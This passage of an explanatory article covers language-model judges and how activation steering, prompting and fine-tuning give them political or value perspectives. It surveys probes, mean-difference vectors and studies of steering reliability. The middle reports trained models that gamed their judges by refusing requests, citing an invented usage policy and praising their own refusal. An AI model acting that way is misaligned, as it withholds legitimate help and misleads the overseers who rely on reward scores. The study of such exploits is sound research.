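# Steering the internal activations of language-model judges toward political and value perspectives

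## What a language-model judge is and how it can be given a perspective

A language-model judge is a language model that scores, compares or labels texts, usually texts that other language models wrote. Developers use such judges because human raters are slow and expensive, and because many tasks, such as writing a summary, giving advice or writing an essay on a political question, have no answer key against which a program could check the result. The judge's output, called its verdict, may be reported as an evaluation result or used as a reward to train the next model. When texts concern questions on which people disagree because their values differ, a developer may want to choose the standpoint from which the judge evaluates them, for instance to estimate how conservative readers would rate an answer or to build a panel of judges with different politics. That standpoint is the judge's assigned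 perspective. Most developers assign it with a written instruction. Activation steering, a newer method, changes the numbers that the model computes internally while it runs, without changing the instruction or the model's stored parameters.

### Three formats for a verdict

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) includes the test question "What are the biggest costs of an open US border with Mexico?" Suppose two models answer it. Answer A lists spending on schools and hospitals, pressure on low wages, and smuggling. Answer B covers the same costs more briefly, then notes that immigration also brings economic gains and that few politicians propose a fully open border.

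In the score format, the judge reads one answer at a time and returns a number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical template, in which the judge writes some reasoning and then an integer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. A judge might give A a 6 and B an 8. In the choice format, the judge reads both answers and names the better one, here B. In the label format, it assigns each answer a category, here "one-sided" for A and "not one-sided" for B. A reader who thinks the question deserved a straight reply would say that B changes the subject. That reader might give A an 8 and B a 5, choose A as the better answer, and label B "one-sided", and neither set of verdicts would contain a factual mistake.

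Software can also read the probabilities behind a judge's printed verdict. Before a model prints "7", it computes a probability for every possible next word or number, and Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) used these probabilities for scoring in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. If 7 has a probability of 60% and 8 has 40%, the score is their weighted average, 7.4. In the choice format, they used the probabilities of "1" and "2" as a graded preference. They also ran every pair twice, reversing the order of the answers the second time, and averaged the results, because the order alone can sway the choice, especially in smaller models.

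A judge's verdict can change with the answer format. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked Google's open model Gemma-3-12B how similar two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake were. The model rated them 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked for a yes-or-no label on the same pair. A change of perspective that appears in one format may therefore not appear in another.

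### From verdict to training signal

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of fitting a model to people's preferences, into four steps. People rank a model's outputs, the developers combine the rankings, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the first model toward outputs with a high predicted reward. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback replaces the people with a judge. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) expresses this change by replacing P_human(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x), the probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to y₂ for prompt x, with a model's probability P_AI(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x).

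The first effort of this kind, *Constitutional AI* (2022), used the choice format. The judge read a conversation, two responses and one of sixteen written principles, chosen at random, and its probabilities for (A) and (B) became the training targets for the reward model. The judge supplied 182,831 comparisons about harmlessness, while people supplied those about helpfulness. Under one principle, the judge had to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give, so the prompt assigned it a value perspective, though a broad one.

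Later methods often skip the reward model. Lee and colleagues also fed a judge's score from 1 to 10 straight into training. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, did the same with scores from 0 to 9. In their set-up the model writes several answers to one prompt, and each answer's reward r counts only relative to its group:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

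Suppose four answers to the border question score 8, 6, 6 and 4. The mean is 6, the standard deviation is about 1.41, and the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. A judge that scores every answer two points lower produces the same advantages, so uniform harshness doesn't affect training. A judge with the opposite perspective, which scores the answers 4, 6, 6 and 8, reverses the signs, so training pushes the model toward the answer it would otherwise have learned to avoid.

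Researchers can also turn a judge's labels into rewards. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a judge mark each criterion on a checklist True or False. They calculated the reward by adding up the weights of the criteria met and dividing by the total of the positive weights.

A model can also learn to exploit the weaknesses of the judge that scores it in training. Liu and colleagues found that some of their trained models learned to refuse the request, cite an invented usage policy and then praise their own refusal. These responses earned high scores even from stronger judges that were not used in the training. The experiment was not political, but a model could exploit small errors in a judge's perspective in the same way. According to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), the company uses reinforcement learning on political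 content, rewarding its models for responses that fit written traits such as discussing political topics objectively.

### Judges already have a standpoint

A judge without an assigned perspective still gives some considerations more weight than others. When Anthropic gave its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 the same instructions for grading political even-handedness, the two models agreed on 92% of response pairs. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* attributes part of the disagreement to emphasis. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response was polite and neutral but did not do what the user asked, while Claude failed it.

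Khetan and Khetan (2026), in *PoliticsBench*, tried to calibrate judges directly on political content. Their benchmark puts models through role-play scenarios and has judges grade each response from 0 to 20 on ten traits, five they class as liberal and five as conservative. They shift each grade to a scale from −10 to +10, multiply it by a weight (positive for liberal traits, negative for conservative ones) and add up the results, so that +100 is fully left and −100 fully right. They picked Grok-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude-3.7-Sonnet as judges for their differing politics. The judges also graded three control responses, and the mean scores were +50.1 for the clearly left-leaning one, −62.3 for the clearly right-leaning one and +15.5 for the balanced one.

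So the judges can tell left from right, but the balanced text's score of +15.5 is harder to interpret. The judges may share a lean that makes the centre look left-wing to them, or the supposedly balanced text may tilt left. The scoring scheme could also explain the result, because it counts "nuanced pragmatism" as a left trait (weight +0.875) and "moral certainty" as a right one (weight −1). A balanced text will tend to be nuanced and uncertain almost by definition. Suppose it gets 18 for nuance, 5 for certainty and a neutral 10 on everything else. Subtracting the neutral 10 gives +8 and −5, and the total is 8 × 0.875 + (−5) × (−1) = +12, even if neither the text nor the judge has a political lean. The small spread of the scores for this control (a standard deviation of 1.6, against 7.8 and 10.6 for the partisan ones) also suggests a common cause, since judges chosen for different leans should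 have given more varied scores if their individual leans were responsible.

Seven of the eight models tested on the benchmark averaged between about +25 and +39. If neutral is really +15 on this scale, much of their apparent leftward lean disappears.

*Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat countries in conflict, shows how to separate a judge's effect on the scores from the effect of the text. A second judge from another model family rescored every pair of responses, both judges rescored some pairs with the countries' names hidden, and two people rated 50 pairs without seeing the judges' scores. Hiding the names barely changed the scores, which is evidence against a strong country bias in the judges. Human ratings of the PoliticsBench control would be a similar check.

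Questionnaires are probably a poor guide to the default politics of a judge's verdicts, because the lean they measure can change with who is asking and the kind of question. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), six models all leaned left on the Political Compass Test, but their survey answers moved to the right when the person asking was introduced as a conservative Republican. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, found the usual left lean on a Swiss voting questionnaire, but on actual referendum proposals the models agreed most with centrist parties. Neither study had the models judge anything.

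### Prompting, fine-tuning and steering

A developer can set the perspective deliberately in three ways, which *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes by what they change. Prompting changes the input, for example by adding "Rate this answer as a conservative voter would." It needs no training and works on any model, but the result can depend on phrasing and the order of examples, and persona prompts can fail in other ways. Fine-tuning changes the weights, the model's stored parameters, for example through further training on verdicts from conservative raters. It tends to set the perspective more firmly, but it requires data and computation, can damage other abilities, and is hard to undo. Steering changes the activations, the vectors of numbers that the model computes afresh for each input, and turning it off restores the original judge.

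*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) reserves the word "steering" for changes to a model's activations at run time. Some writers also call any instruction "steering", but the narrower sense is more useful here. Steering in this sense is closely related to fine-tuning, because adding a fixed vector to a layer's output is mathematically the same as changing that layer's bias, one of its stored parameters (*Why Steering Works*, 2026). It also differs from prompting. According to *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026), successfully steering a model to some behaviour does not imply that any prompt would produce the same behaviour.

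Researchers disagree about how reliable steering is. Ostermann and colleagues rate the most common kind of steering as reliable and prompting as mixed, but *When is Your LLM Steerable?* cites several studies that found steering fragile and very sensitive to how strongly it is applied. Both assessments concern language models in general, not judges.

### The basic operation

Most language models are transformers, which split their input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector for each position. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer computes an update from the vectors and adds it to them, and these running vectors are called the residual stream. The final vector at the last position determines the probabilities of the next token, which for a judge may be "7", "A" or "one-sided".

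Steering adds one more term along the way. In the form given by *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026), at a chosen layer

h' = h + αv

where h is the activation, v the steering vector, and α the steering strength. The vector gives the direction of the push, α its size, and a negative α reverses it. Researchers usually compute v by comparing the model's activations on two contrasting sets of texts.

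Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to see what happens. Let h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), a vector of length 1. With α = 2 the new activation is

h' = (2 + 2 × 0.6, 1 + 2 × 0.8) = (3.2, 2.6)

Suppose the rest of the network computes the margin for answer A over answer B as the first coordinate minus 1.5 times the second, and the logistic function turns this margin into the probability of A. Without steering, the margin is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so the probability of A is 0.62 and the judge chooses A. Steering with α = 2 changes the margin to 3.2 − 3.9 = −0.7, which lowers the probability of A to 0.33 and changes the verdict to B. At α = −2, the probability of A rises to 0.85. For α between 0 and about 0.83, steering weakens the preference for A but doesn't change the verdict. The effect also depends on the steering vector's direction. The vector (0.6, 0.4) would leave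 the margin at 0.5 for any α, because its two effects on the margin cancel.

In a real network, the layers after the steered one follow no such simple rule. They process the altered vector in ways that depend on the rest of the input, so the same vector can have different effects in different contexts, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes. Controls are therefore important. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), which steered written responses rather than verdicts, added αv at layer 40 at every token position. It kept the choice of words deterministic and included a run with α = 0, so any difference between the steered outputs had to come from α.

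Steering a model's activations requires access to its weights, or at least to a server that lets outside code change activations mid-run. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026), an add-on for the model-serving program vLLM, allows this through a configuration that specifies the layers, the vector and the coefficient, which a user can override for each request. Commercial interfaces generally offer much less access. When Anthropic used GPT-5 as a judge, it could not obtain the token probabilities. Outsiders can give GPT-5 a perspective by prompt but cannot add a vector to its activations, so outside research on steered judges has to use models with openly available weights.

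### Four yardsticks

A steering vector can change a judge's verdicts without giving the judge the intended perspective. Whether it gives the judge that perspective depends on several properties that are easy to confuse with one another.

Consistency means that a judge's verdict stays the same when the wording, answer order, format or topic changes in ways that the perspective treats as irrelevant. Fidelity means that its verdicts agree with those of people who actually hold the perspective. The invented example below shows the difference with two judges that are asked to judge as conservative readers would. For each topic, they choose between an answer that favours stricter policy and one that favours looser policy, first in the original wording and then with the question reworded and the order of the answers swapped.

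| Topic | Choice of most conservative readers | Judge 1: original / reworded | Judge 2: original / reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Border patrol funding | stricter | stricter / stricter | stricter / stricter |
| Deadlines for asylum claims | stricter | stricter / stricter | stricter / looser |
| Visas for farm workers | looser | stricter / stricter | looser / looser |
| Deportation after a violent crime | stricter | stricter / stricter | stricter / stricter |
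| Status of people brought in as children | looser | stricter / stricter | looser / looser |

Judge 1 never changes its verdict when a question is reworded, so its consistency is 5 out of 5, but it matches the readers in only 6 of 10 verdicts. Judge 2 matches them in 9 of 10 but changes its verdict once, so its consistency is 4 out of 5. If we tested the judges only by rewording the questions, we would wrongly choose Judge 1.

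Judge 1 also shows caricature, meaning that it portrays people who hold a perspective as more extreme, more uniform or more stereotypical than they are. A judge can caricature a group and still agree with most of its members. If 60 of 100 conservative readers prefer the stricter answer, a judge that always picks the stricter answer agrees with those 60 but ignores the other 40. Comparing the judge's probabilities with the readers' actual split would reveal this.

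Measuring a steered judge's fidelity requires deciding whose verdicts to compare it with. Coyne distinguishes annotators who extend the designers' own views, those who provide evidence about some fact (including what a community believes), and those who have authority to decide on behalf of a population. In the first case, the judge should be compared with the designers' own verdicts. Fidelity as defined here applies to the other two cases, where high agreement among raters does not prove validity because real holders of a perspective disagree with one another.

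Judgment quality is accuracy on matters that should not depend on the perspective, such as factual correctness, relevance and clarity. If Answer A misstated the number of border crossings, a conservative judge and a progressive one should both mark it down. Quality can fall while consistency rises, as Zhang and colleagues found in unsteered judges of medical and scientific answers. They compared True/False labels with ratings from 0 to 10, treating the majority vote of three stronger models as the correct verdict. Ratings were more repeatable than labels in seven of eight settings. With the larger of the two judges, ratings were less accurate than labels in all four settings, and in at least three of those they were also more repeatable.

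## Finding a direction for an ideology or a value

Researchers estimate steering vectors from examples. They may train a probe on labeled examples, subtract the average activations for one set of texts from those for a contrasting set, or have the model play a character and do the same subtraction with activations from its own responses. The studies of political and value directions below tested these directions on models that wrote texts or answered questionnaires, not on judges.

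### A regression probe on labelled examples

A probe predicts a property from a model's activations. Suppose there are N examples, each with an activation vector xᵢ and a numerical label yᵢ, such as a score for how conservative the speaker is. Ridge regression chooses the weights θ that minimise

Σ (yᵢ − θ·xᵢ)² + λ‖θ‖²

The prediction θ·xᵢ multiplies each coordinate of the activation by its weight and sums the results. The first term penalises prediction errors, and the second penalises large weights to keep the probe from fitting the noise in a small sample. λ sets the strength of the second penalty. Since θ has one weight per coordinate, it is also a direction in activation space, and moving an activation along it raises the predicted label.

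Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, wrote 552 prompts, one for each member of the 2019–2021 US Congress and one for the president. Each prompt asked for a statement by the named politician and ended with "In 2019, [name] said that". They recorded the activations of three small open models (Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b-instruct and Vicuna-7b) and trained a separate probe on each attention head to predict the politician's DW-NOMINATE score, which political scientists calculate from roll-call votes and which runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Attention heads are components that move information between word positions, and the Llama model has 1,024 of them.

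The probes were trained on half the lawmakers and predicted the scores of the other half. The best single head in each model reached a rank correlation of 0.854, 0.846 and 0.861 (1 means that predicted and true scores put the lawmakers in the same order). Averaging the 32 best heads raised this to between 0.864 and 0.885. Probes trained on shuffled scores reached only about 0.15. Probes that could fit curves did no better overall than linear ones, which suggests that a linear direction captures most of what the heads encode.

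Party membership alone could explain much of the 0.85. If the two parties are of equal size and their scores don't overlap, a probe that separated the parties but ordered the members within each at random would already reach 0.75. Reaching 0.85 then takes a correlation of only about 0.4 within each party. The direction separates Democrats from Republicans, but it is much less precise about who is a moderate.

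The models might also have memorised the lawmakers' scores. To test this, Kim and colleagues applied the same probes, without retraining, to prompts naming 400 news outlets, and compared the predictions with slant ratings from politically balanced panels of analysts. The correlations were 0.798, 0.764 and 0.720, so the direction isn't specific to politicians or their votes. But outlets also have well-known reputations, so the test still measures what a model associates with a name.

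They then used the probe weights as steering vectors. In each of the chosen heads they replaced the activation x with

x' = x + ασθ

where σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations, and repeated this for every word the model generated. Three models, nine issues, six numbers of heads (16 to 96) and seven strengths (−30 to 30) made 1,134 short essays. GPT-4o rated the slant of each on a seven-point scale, after its ratings of a sample had agreed closely with the average of ten people of mixed politics (an intraclass correlation of 0.91).

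With at least 64 heads steered, the correlation between steering strength and the essays' slant was 0.607 for Llama, 0.396 for Mistral and 0.381 for Vicuna. Squaring these correlations suggests that strength accounted for roughly 37% of the variation in slant in Llama and about 15% in the other two. Steering worked best on immigration and abortion and worst on free speech and trust in science. The essays became incoherent or thin when the strength exceeded 30 in either direction. Although the vector orders lawmakers well, it gave fairly loose control over what the models wrote.

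### The mean difference between contrasting texts

A simpler construction needs no training. It takes n texts that express a position and m texts that express the opposite, and subtracts one average activation from the other:

v = (1/n) Σ hᵢ⁺ − (1/m) Σ hⱼ⁻

Here is an invented example with two-dimensional activations, in which each topic has one right-leaning and one left-leaning text.

| Topic | Right-leaning text | Left-leaning text |
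|---|---|---|
| Taxes | (2, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Guns | (4, 3) | (3, 3) |
| Immigration | (6, 5) | (5, 5) |
| Mean | (4, 3) | (3, 3) |

The mean difference is v = (4, 3) − (3, 3) = (1, 0). Adding v to the activation of any left-leaning text gives exactly the activation of the right-leaning text on the same topic, so v is nearly ideal for steering.

However, v is a poor detector of political leaning. The right-leaning texts score 2, 4 and 6 along v, and the left-leaning ones score 1, 3 and 5. These scores overlap because topic changes the first coordinate more than politics does, and the right-leaning text scores higher in only 6 of the 9 possible pairs. A trained classifier would instead find the direction (1, −1), which subtracts the influence of topic, so every right-leaning text scores 1 and every left-leaning text scores 0. But adding (1, −1) to the left-leaning text on guns gives (4, 2),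 which matches none of the right-leaning texts. The direction that best separates the two sides is therefore different from the one that turns a left-leaning text into a right-leaning one.

### Congressional tweets and the single left-right axis

The same gap appears in real data. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) ran 190,491 tweets by members of Congress through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. She trained logistic regression probes, which predict a category instead of a number, to tell Republicans' tweets from Democrats'. She scored the probes by area under the curve, the chance that a random Republican tweet scores higher than a random Democratic one. Guessing gives 0.5.

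At layer 18 of 32, the trained probe scored 0.945 (0.935 on held-out tweets) and the mean difference only 0.715. Tam infers from this gap that the model represents partisanship in several dimensions, which the class means alone cannot capture. That doesn't follow, because the gap is even wider in the invented example (1 against 0.67), where the texts differ politically in only one way. The gap shows that tweets also vary along the mean difference for reasons unrelated to party. Since one trained direction separates the parties so well, the result is compatible with a single dominant party axis.

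Tam has better evidence that the direction combines several topics and styles of attack. She trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of 64 "features" from a dictionary of 32,768. Of the ten features with the most weight in predicting party, five had recognisable political themes. One responded to Republican attacks on the Biden administration over taxes, immigration enforcement and energy, and another to Democratic tweets about voting rights. The direction may also depend on which party holds power, because the party out of power attacks the administration.

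Tam also asked the model which party a tweet's author belonged to, a labelling task much like a judge's, and it was right 64.4% of the time. The model's activations evidently contained partisan information that its answers didn't reflect, although accuracy and area under the curve are different measures and many tweets carry no partisan signal.

### Evidence for several political dimensions

A single left-right axis doesn't describe people's political views well. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found correlations of only 0.21, 0.36 and 0.27 between economic and social positions in three collections of real chatbot conversations, so someone who wanted lower taxes was just slightly more likely than others to be socially conservative. A single left-right vector would shift a judge's economic and social positions together.

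Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, built separate vectors for four dimensions: economic (equality versus markets), diplomatic (global versus national), civil (liberty versus authority) and social (progress versus tradition). GPT-4o wrote statements from the left and right side of each dimension about the events in 970 news headlines. The researchers compared three ways of constructing the vectors on eight open models: the probe, the mean difference and the first principal component, which is the direction along which the differences between paired texts vary most.

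Trained probes classified new statements best, with average accuracies of 92% to 96% depending on the model. Accuracy ranged from 64% to 92% for the mean difference and from 50% to 84% for the principal component. A probe trained on a single left-right axis did about as well as the dimension-specific probes on statements like those in its training data. It lost accuracy on items from a political questionnaire and a media-bias survey, while the dimension-specific probes remained accurate.

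In the early layers, vectors computed for different concepts may not separate those concepts. Hu and colleagues measured the overlap between vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for right angles and −1 for opposite directions. In layer 8 of Llama-3-8B, the principal-component vectors for economic equality, a left-wing position, and civil authority, a right-wing one, had a similarity of 0.85. Steering toward redistribution at that layer might also have made the model more authoritarian. By layer 28, the similarity had dropped to −0.17. Hu and colleagues describe the early overlap as a confusion of political concepts. It could also mean that neither vector represented politics yet, since left and right texts were barely distinguishable in the early layers.

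### What alignment training leaves in place

Most open models that could serve as judges have gone through alignment training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. This training usually makes a model list arguments on both sides of political questions. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) examined whether it also removes the partisan direction. Tam used 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Medicare for All would...", to compare Llama 3.1 8B before and after alignment training.

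The raw model's activations ranged from −0.5 to 1.253 when projected onto the partisan direction. The aligned model's ranged only from −0.011 to 0.388, and its completions were balanced throughout. Five features with clear policy content, including the attacks on Biden, were sometimes active in the raw model but never in the aligned one. Yet the aligned model still separates Republican from Democratic tweets almost perfectly, so the training did not erase the distinction. It is less certain that the direction is the same in both models, because Tam trained the probe only on the aligned model and warns against reading the raw model's scores as partisan positions.

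The aligned model's scores also centre on 0.169, on the Republican side, though its text doesn't lean right. Most of this offset reflects the average of the tweets used to build the dictionary. The feature that contributes most responds to numbered points, cited statistics and a formal tone, which happened to be more common in Republican tweets. A well-organised answer would therefore score slightly more Republican on this probe, whatever its content.

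Tam then added individual feature directions to both models' activations. At a strength of 6, the anti-Biden feature led the raw model to call federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the aligned model still described them neutrally. The partisan score rose by 1.46 in both models. The rises had to be equal because adding a fixed vector always changes the projection by the same amount, but the difference in the text is informative. Tam concludes that alignment training cut the connection between the partisan direction and the output.

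"Weakened" would fit the evidence better than "cut". Steering along the full probe direction at the same strength moved the score by 12, about eight times as far as steering along the feature did. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, pushes along the probe direction made the aligned model's text partisan. Steering along the feature may have been too weak a push.

### Vectors for Schwartz values and moral foundations

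A perspective can also consist of values rather than party positions. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz distinguishes ten basic values, including security, tradition, achievement, benevolence and universalism. In *VISPA*, Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built vectors for these ten and 21 others, such as utilitarianism, karma and honour.

They first had a language model write pairs of responses to the same scenario, one that strongly expressed the value and one that avoided or opposed it. Keeping the scenario fixed matters because if all the texts about tradition concerned weddings and all the contrasting texts concerned start-ups, the vector would partly encode weddings. They built three variants from these pairs.

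The projection-based variant takes the difference hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻ for each pair and uses the first principal component of the differences as v, with a fixed strength of 1. The averaging-based variant uses the mean difference, with a default strength of 0.5. The probe-calibrated variant trains a logistic probe

P(h) = σ(w·h + b)

where σ is here the logistic function, and sets v = w/‖w‖. For each input it then chooses the smallest strength ε for which the probe's confidence P(h + εv) reaches a threshold P₀. Because w·v = ‖w‖, the solution is

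ε = (logit(P₀) − w·h − b) / ‖w‖

or zero if the confidence is already high enough. With P₀ = 0.9 (whose logit is 2.2), w·h + b = −1 and ‖w‖ = 2, the strength is 3.2/2 = 1.6.

For writing, this calibration avoids steering the model harder than necessary. It produced gibberish in 0.7% of texts, compared with 6.8% for the projection-based variant and 11.9% for averaging, although 17.3% of its output was repetitive. It could cause a problem for a judge that scores two answers separately, because it would steer the judge little or not at all on the answer that already expresses the value and strongly on the other. The two scores would then reflect different amounts of steering.

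Zheng and colleagues combined the steered texts with a second, unsteered model and counted how many of the values relevant to a health dilemma the final answer covered. Coverage was 35.9% with Llama 2 7B as the second model, compared with 23.1% for a method based on persona prompts. The persona prompts did better with two Qwen models. Random vectors did worse than the value vectors, which suggests that the directions carry relevant content.

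Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, used the mean difference for the five concerns of Moral Foundations Theory (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity). They collected about 200 short scenarios for each concern, recorded the activation at the last token, and scaled each vector to length 1. They added breaches of mere convention as a control. What a vector represents depends on the comparison set. A care vector computed against convention includes whatever all moral violations have in common, while one computed against the other foundations contains mainly what is specific to care.

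Across seven models without alignment training, all 35 vectors separated Reddit posts about their foundation from other posts, though sometimes weakly (the lower bound for the area under the curve was 0.55). The directions therefore already form when a model learns to predict text. Alignment training changed their strength differently depending on the developer. For example, it strengthened the care direction in Llama-3.1-8B and weakened the directions for all five foundations in Qwen2.5-7B.

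Steering raised the matching score on a moral questionnaire almost in proportion to its strength in 68 of 70 combinations of model and moral foundation. Yu and colleagues chose the layer that responded best in each model, which somewhat inflates this figure. The vectors also changed answers about Schwartz values and political ideology. Loyalty, authority and sanctity were linked to conservatism, as they are in people, so a judge steered toward sanctity might become more conservative on questions unrelated to sanctity.

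### Persona vectors

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, automated the whole process for character traits. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the only input is a description of the trait in ordinary language. *Neural Transparency* (2025), which applied the method to Llama-3.2-3B, proceeded as follows:

1. A language model wrote five pairs of system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation), one encouraging the trait and one discouraging it, along with questions likely to bring the trait out.
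2. The target model answered every question under every prompt, giving 400 responses.
3. A rater scored how strongly each response showed the trait. Responses to an encouraging prompt stayed in if they scored above 50, and responses to a discouraging one if they scored below 50.
4. The researchers averaged the activations over all tokens of each response, and then over the responses in each group.
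5. They subtracted one group's average from the other's, separately at each layer ℓ:

v_ℓ = mean of h̄_ℓ (trait encouraged) − mean of h̄_ℓ (trait discouraged)

where h̄_ℓ is a response's average activation.

Other studies have varied details of the procedure. *Persona Matters* (2026), which steered a model that writes and scores short answers, used 20 questions per trait and also dropped incoherent responses. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) ran it on 240 traits and kept only those for which enough prompt pairs produced a difference of at least 50 points.

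For a political perspective, the encouraging prompt might be "You are a committed conservative". The vector then comes from the model's own portrayal of a conservative, so any error in how a prompted judge portrays conservatives can carry over to the steered one. The filter may make this worse, because it might remove moderate responses for scoring below 50. The other constructions depend less on the model's portrayals when their labels come from real votes or real authors, as in the work of Tam and of Kim and colleagues. However, Hu and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues also used texts that models wrote to represent each side.

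### Detecting a slant is not judging from it

These contrasts compare conservative texts with progressive ones, or a model speaking as a conservative with the same model speaking as a progressive. None of them compares two ways of judging. A direction that detects a text's slant may not make a model judge from that slant.

In the border example from the previous section, Answer A lists only the drawbacks of an open border. Suppose we take a vector from conservative minus progressive texts and add it to a judge told to mark down one-sided answers. The judge may then treat A as more conservative than it is and lower its score, whereas a conservative reader would have raised it. In that case, the vector would move the score in the wrong direction even if it classified the politics of texts perfectly.

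A closer match would come from having the same judge evaluate the same answers twice, once instructed to evaluate as a conservative and once as a progressive. The researcher would record the activations just before the judge gives each verdict and subtract one set from the other. The content of the answers would cancel out, as topic did in the table of invented activations, and the difference would reflect how the instruction affects the evaluation. Like a persona vector, this direction would depend on the model's idea of a conservative.

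Research on other concepts confirms that a direction can detect a concept well but have little control over the model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke down a probe for true and false statements into sparse features and disabled different sets of them. The features closest to the probe's direction were often not the ones that affected the model's behaviour. Disabling features chosen by both their closeness and how they activated changed the behaviour in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often as when they were chosen by closeness alone.

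*Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) reports that directions that reliably detected empathy only partly shifted automated empathy scores at best, even when the researchers intervened at every layer. Hu and colleagues saw something similar when they steered Mistral-7B to the right on taxing the rich. The middle layers pointed to the word "negative", but the last two layers replaced it with "subject", probably the start of a statement that the question is subjective.

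Vectors can also steer well but detect poorly. Yu and colleagues' moral vectors steered questionnaire answers well, though some barely detected their foundation in Reddit posts. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) partly remedies the mismatch between detection and steering by restricting a probe to the directions that most influence later computation. Median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, while steering improved substantially. An ordinary probe evidently puts part of its weight on directions that the rest of the network hardly uses.

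### What predicts reliable steering

A vector that works on average can still fail on many individual inputs. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) tested mean-difference vectors for a range of behaviours and found that 29% to 43% of samples moved in the opposite direction, depending on the type of prompt used to build the vector. For the six least steerable behaviours, around half did.

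Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked in the activations for signs that steering would fail. In his 36 datasets, Llama-2-7B-Chat chose between two answers about its own behaviour and personality. This resembles a judge's choice format, but the model does not evaluate other texts. He found two predictors of successful steering.

One is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the vector v and the individual differences hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻. If the pairs all differ in roughly the same direction, their mean represents them well. The other is how far apart the two groups lie along v. With m⁺ and m⁻ as the groups' mean scores along v and s₊² and s₋² as their variances, Braun measures this as

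d′ = |m⁺ − m⁻| / √((s₊² + s₋²)/2)

Higher values of either measure went with larger effects and fewer samples that moved the wrong way.

In the invented example, every pair differs by (1, 0), so agreement is a perfect 1. But separation is poor because topic spreads out both groups. The means are 1 apart and each variance is 2.67, so d′ is only 0.61. In Braun's data, the two measures usually rose and fell together. For Tam's tweets, an area under the curve of 0.715 would correspond to a d′ of about 0.8 if the scores were normally distributed, so a partisan vector from the raw mean difference might well be unreliable. Her tweets don't come in matched pairs, so their directional agreement is unknown.

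More data helps only up to a point. Most of Braun's vectors from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector from 500 pairs. Seven ways of writing the prompts produced vectors that pointed in noticeably different directions but worked about equally well. Behaviours that were hard to steer with one type of prompt were generally hard to steer with the others. Braun suspects that some behaviours don't correspond to a straight direction.

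*Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that a sparse feature's similarity to its nearest neighbour in the dictionary predicted how steerable it was, with a rank correlation of magnitude 0.49 in a 9-billion-parameter model. How often features were active together added little to the prediction.

A developer can calculate agreement and separation before steering. For a judge, the activations should come from the judging prompt, because earlier work that Braun cites found vectors often lose their effect when the prompt differs from the one used to build them.

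## Where a judge forms its verdict and how steering moves it

A steering vector changes a verdict by acting on the computation that turns an answer into a score or choice, so its effect depends on where in the network that computation happens. Three studies from 2026 intervened on open models while they were judging and measured the effect on their verdicts. None of them steered ideology. The judges assessed qualities like grammar, similarity and helpfulness, and the vectors represented high ratings or surface biases, such as a reaction to other reviewers' opinions.

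### From the candidate text to the printed score

Feldhus and colleagues traced how five models (two sizes each of Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5, plus Llama-3.1-8B) reach a judgment. The models rated texts from 1 to 5 on five tasks, judging grammar, whether one sentence follows from another, how similar two sentences are, how helpful a response is, and how positive a review is. The grammar prompt contains a sentence and a question about how acceptable it is, and ends with "Rating:".

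In Gemma-3-12B, which has 48 layers numbered from 0, the grammar judgment runs roughly as follows:

1. In layers 6 to 16, attention heads move information between neighbouring words of the sentence.
2. In layers 18 and 19, heads carry information from the sentence to the instruction that follows it.
3. In layers 20 to 26, heads gather it toward the end of the prompt.
4. In layers 44 to 47, heads pass it to the "Rating:" position, where the model picks a digit.

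At the same time, the layers' other components, which process each position separately, prepare the output format. From layer 25 on, some of their features are active on every grammar prompt and indicate only that a number comes next. Features that clearly separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences appear in layers 46 and 47. The similarity task, which compares two sentences, starts later, and the earliest attention head involved in it is in layer 18.

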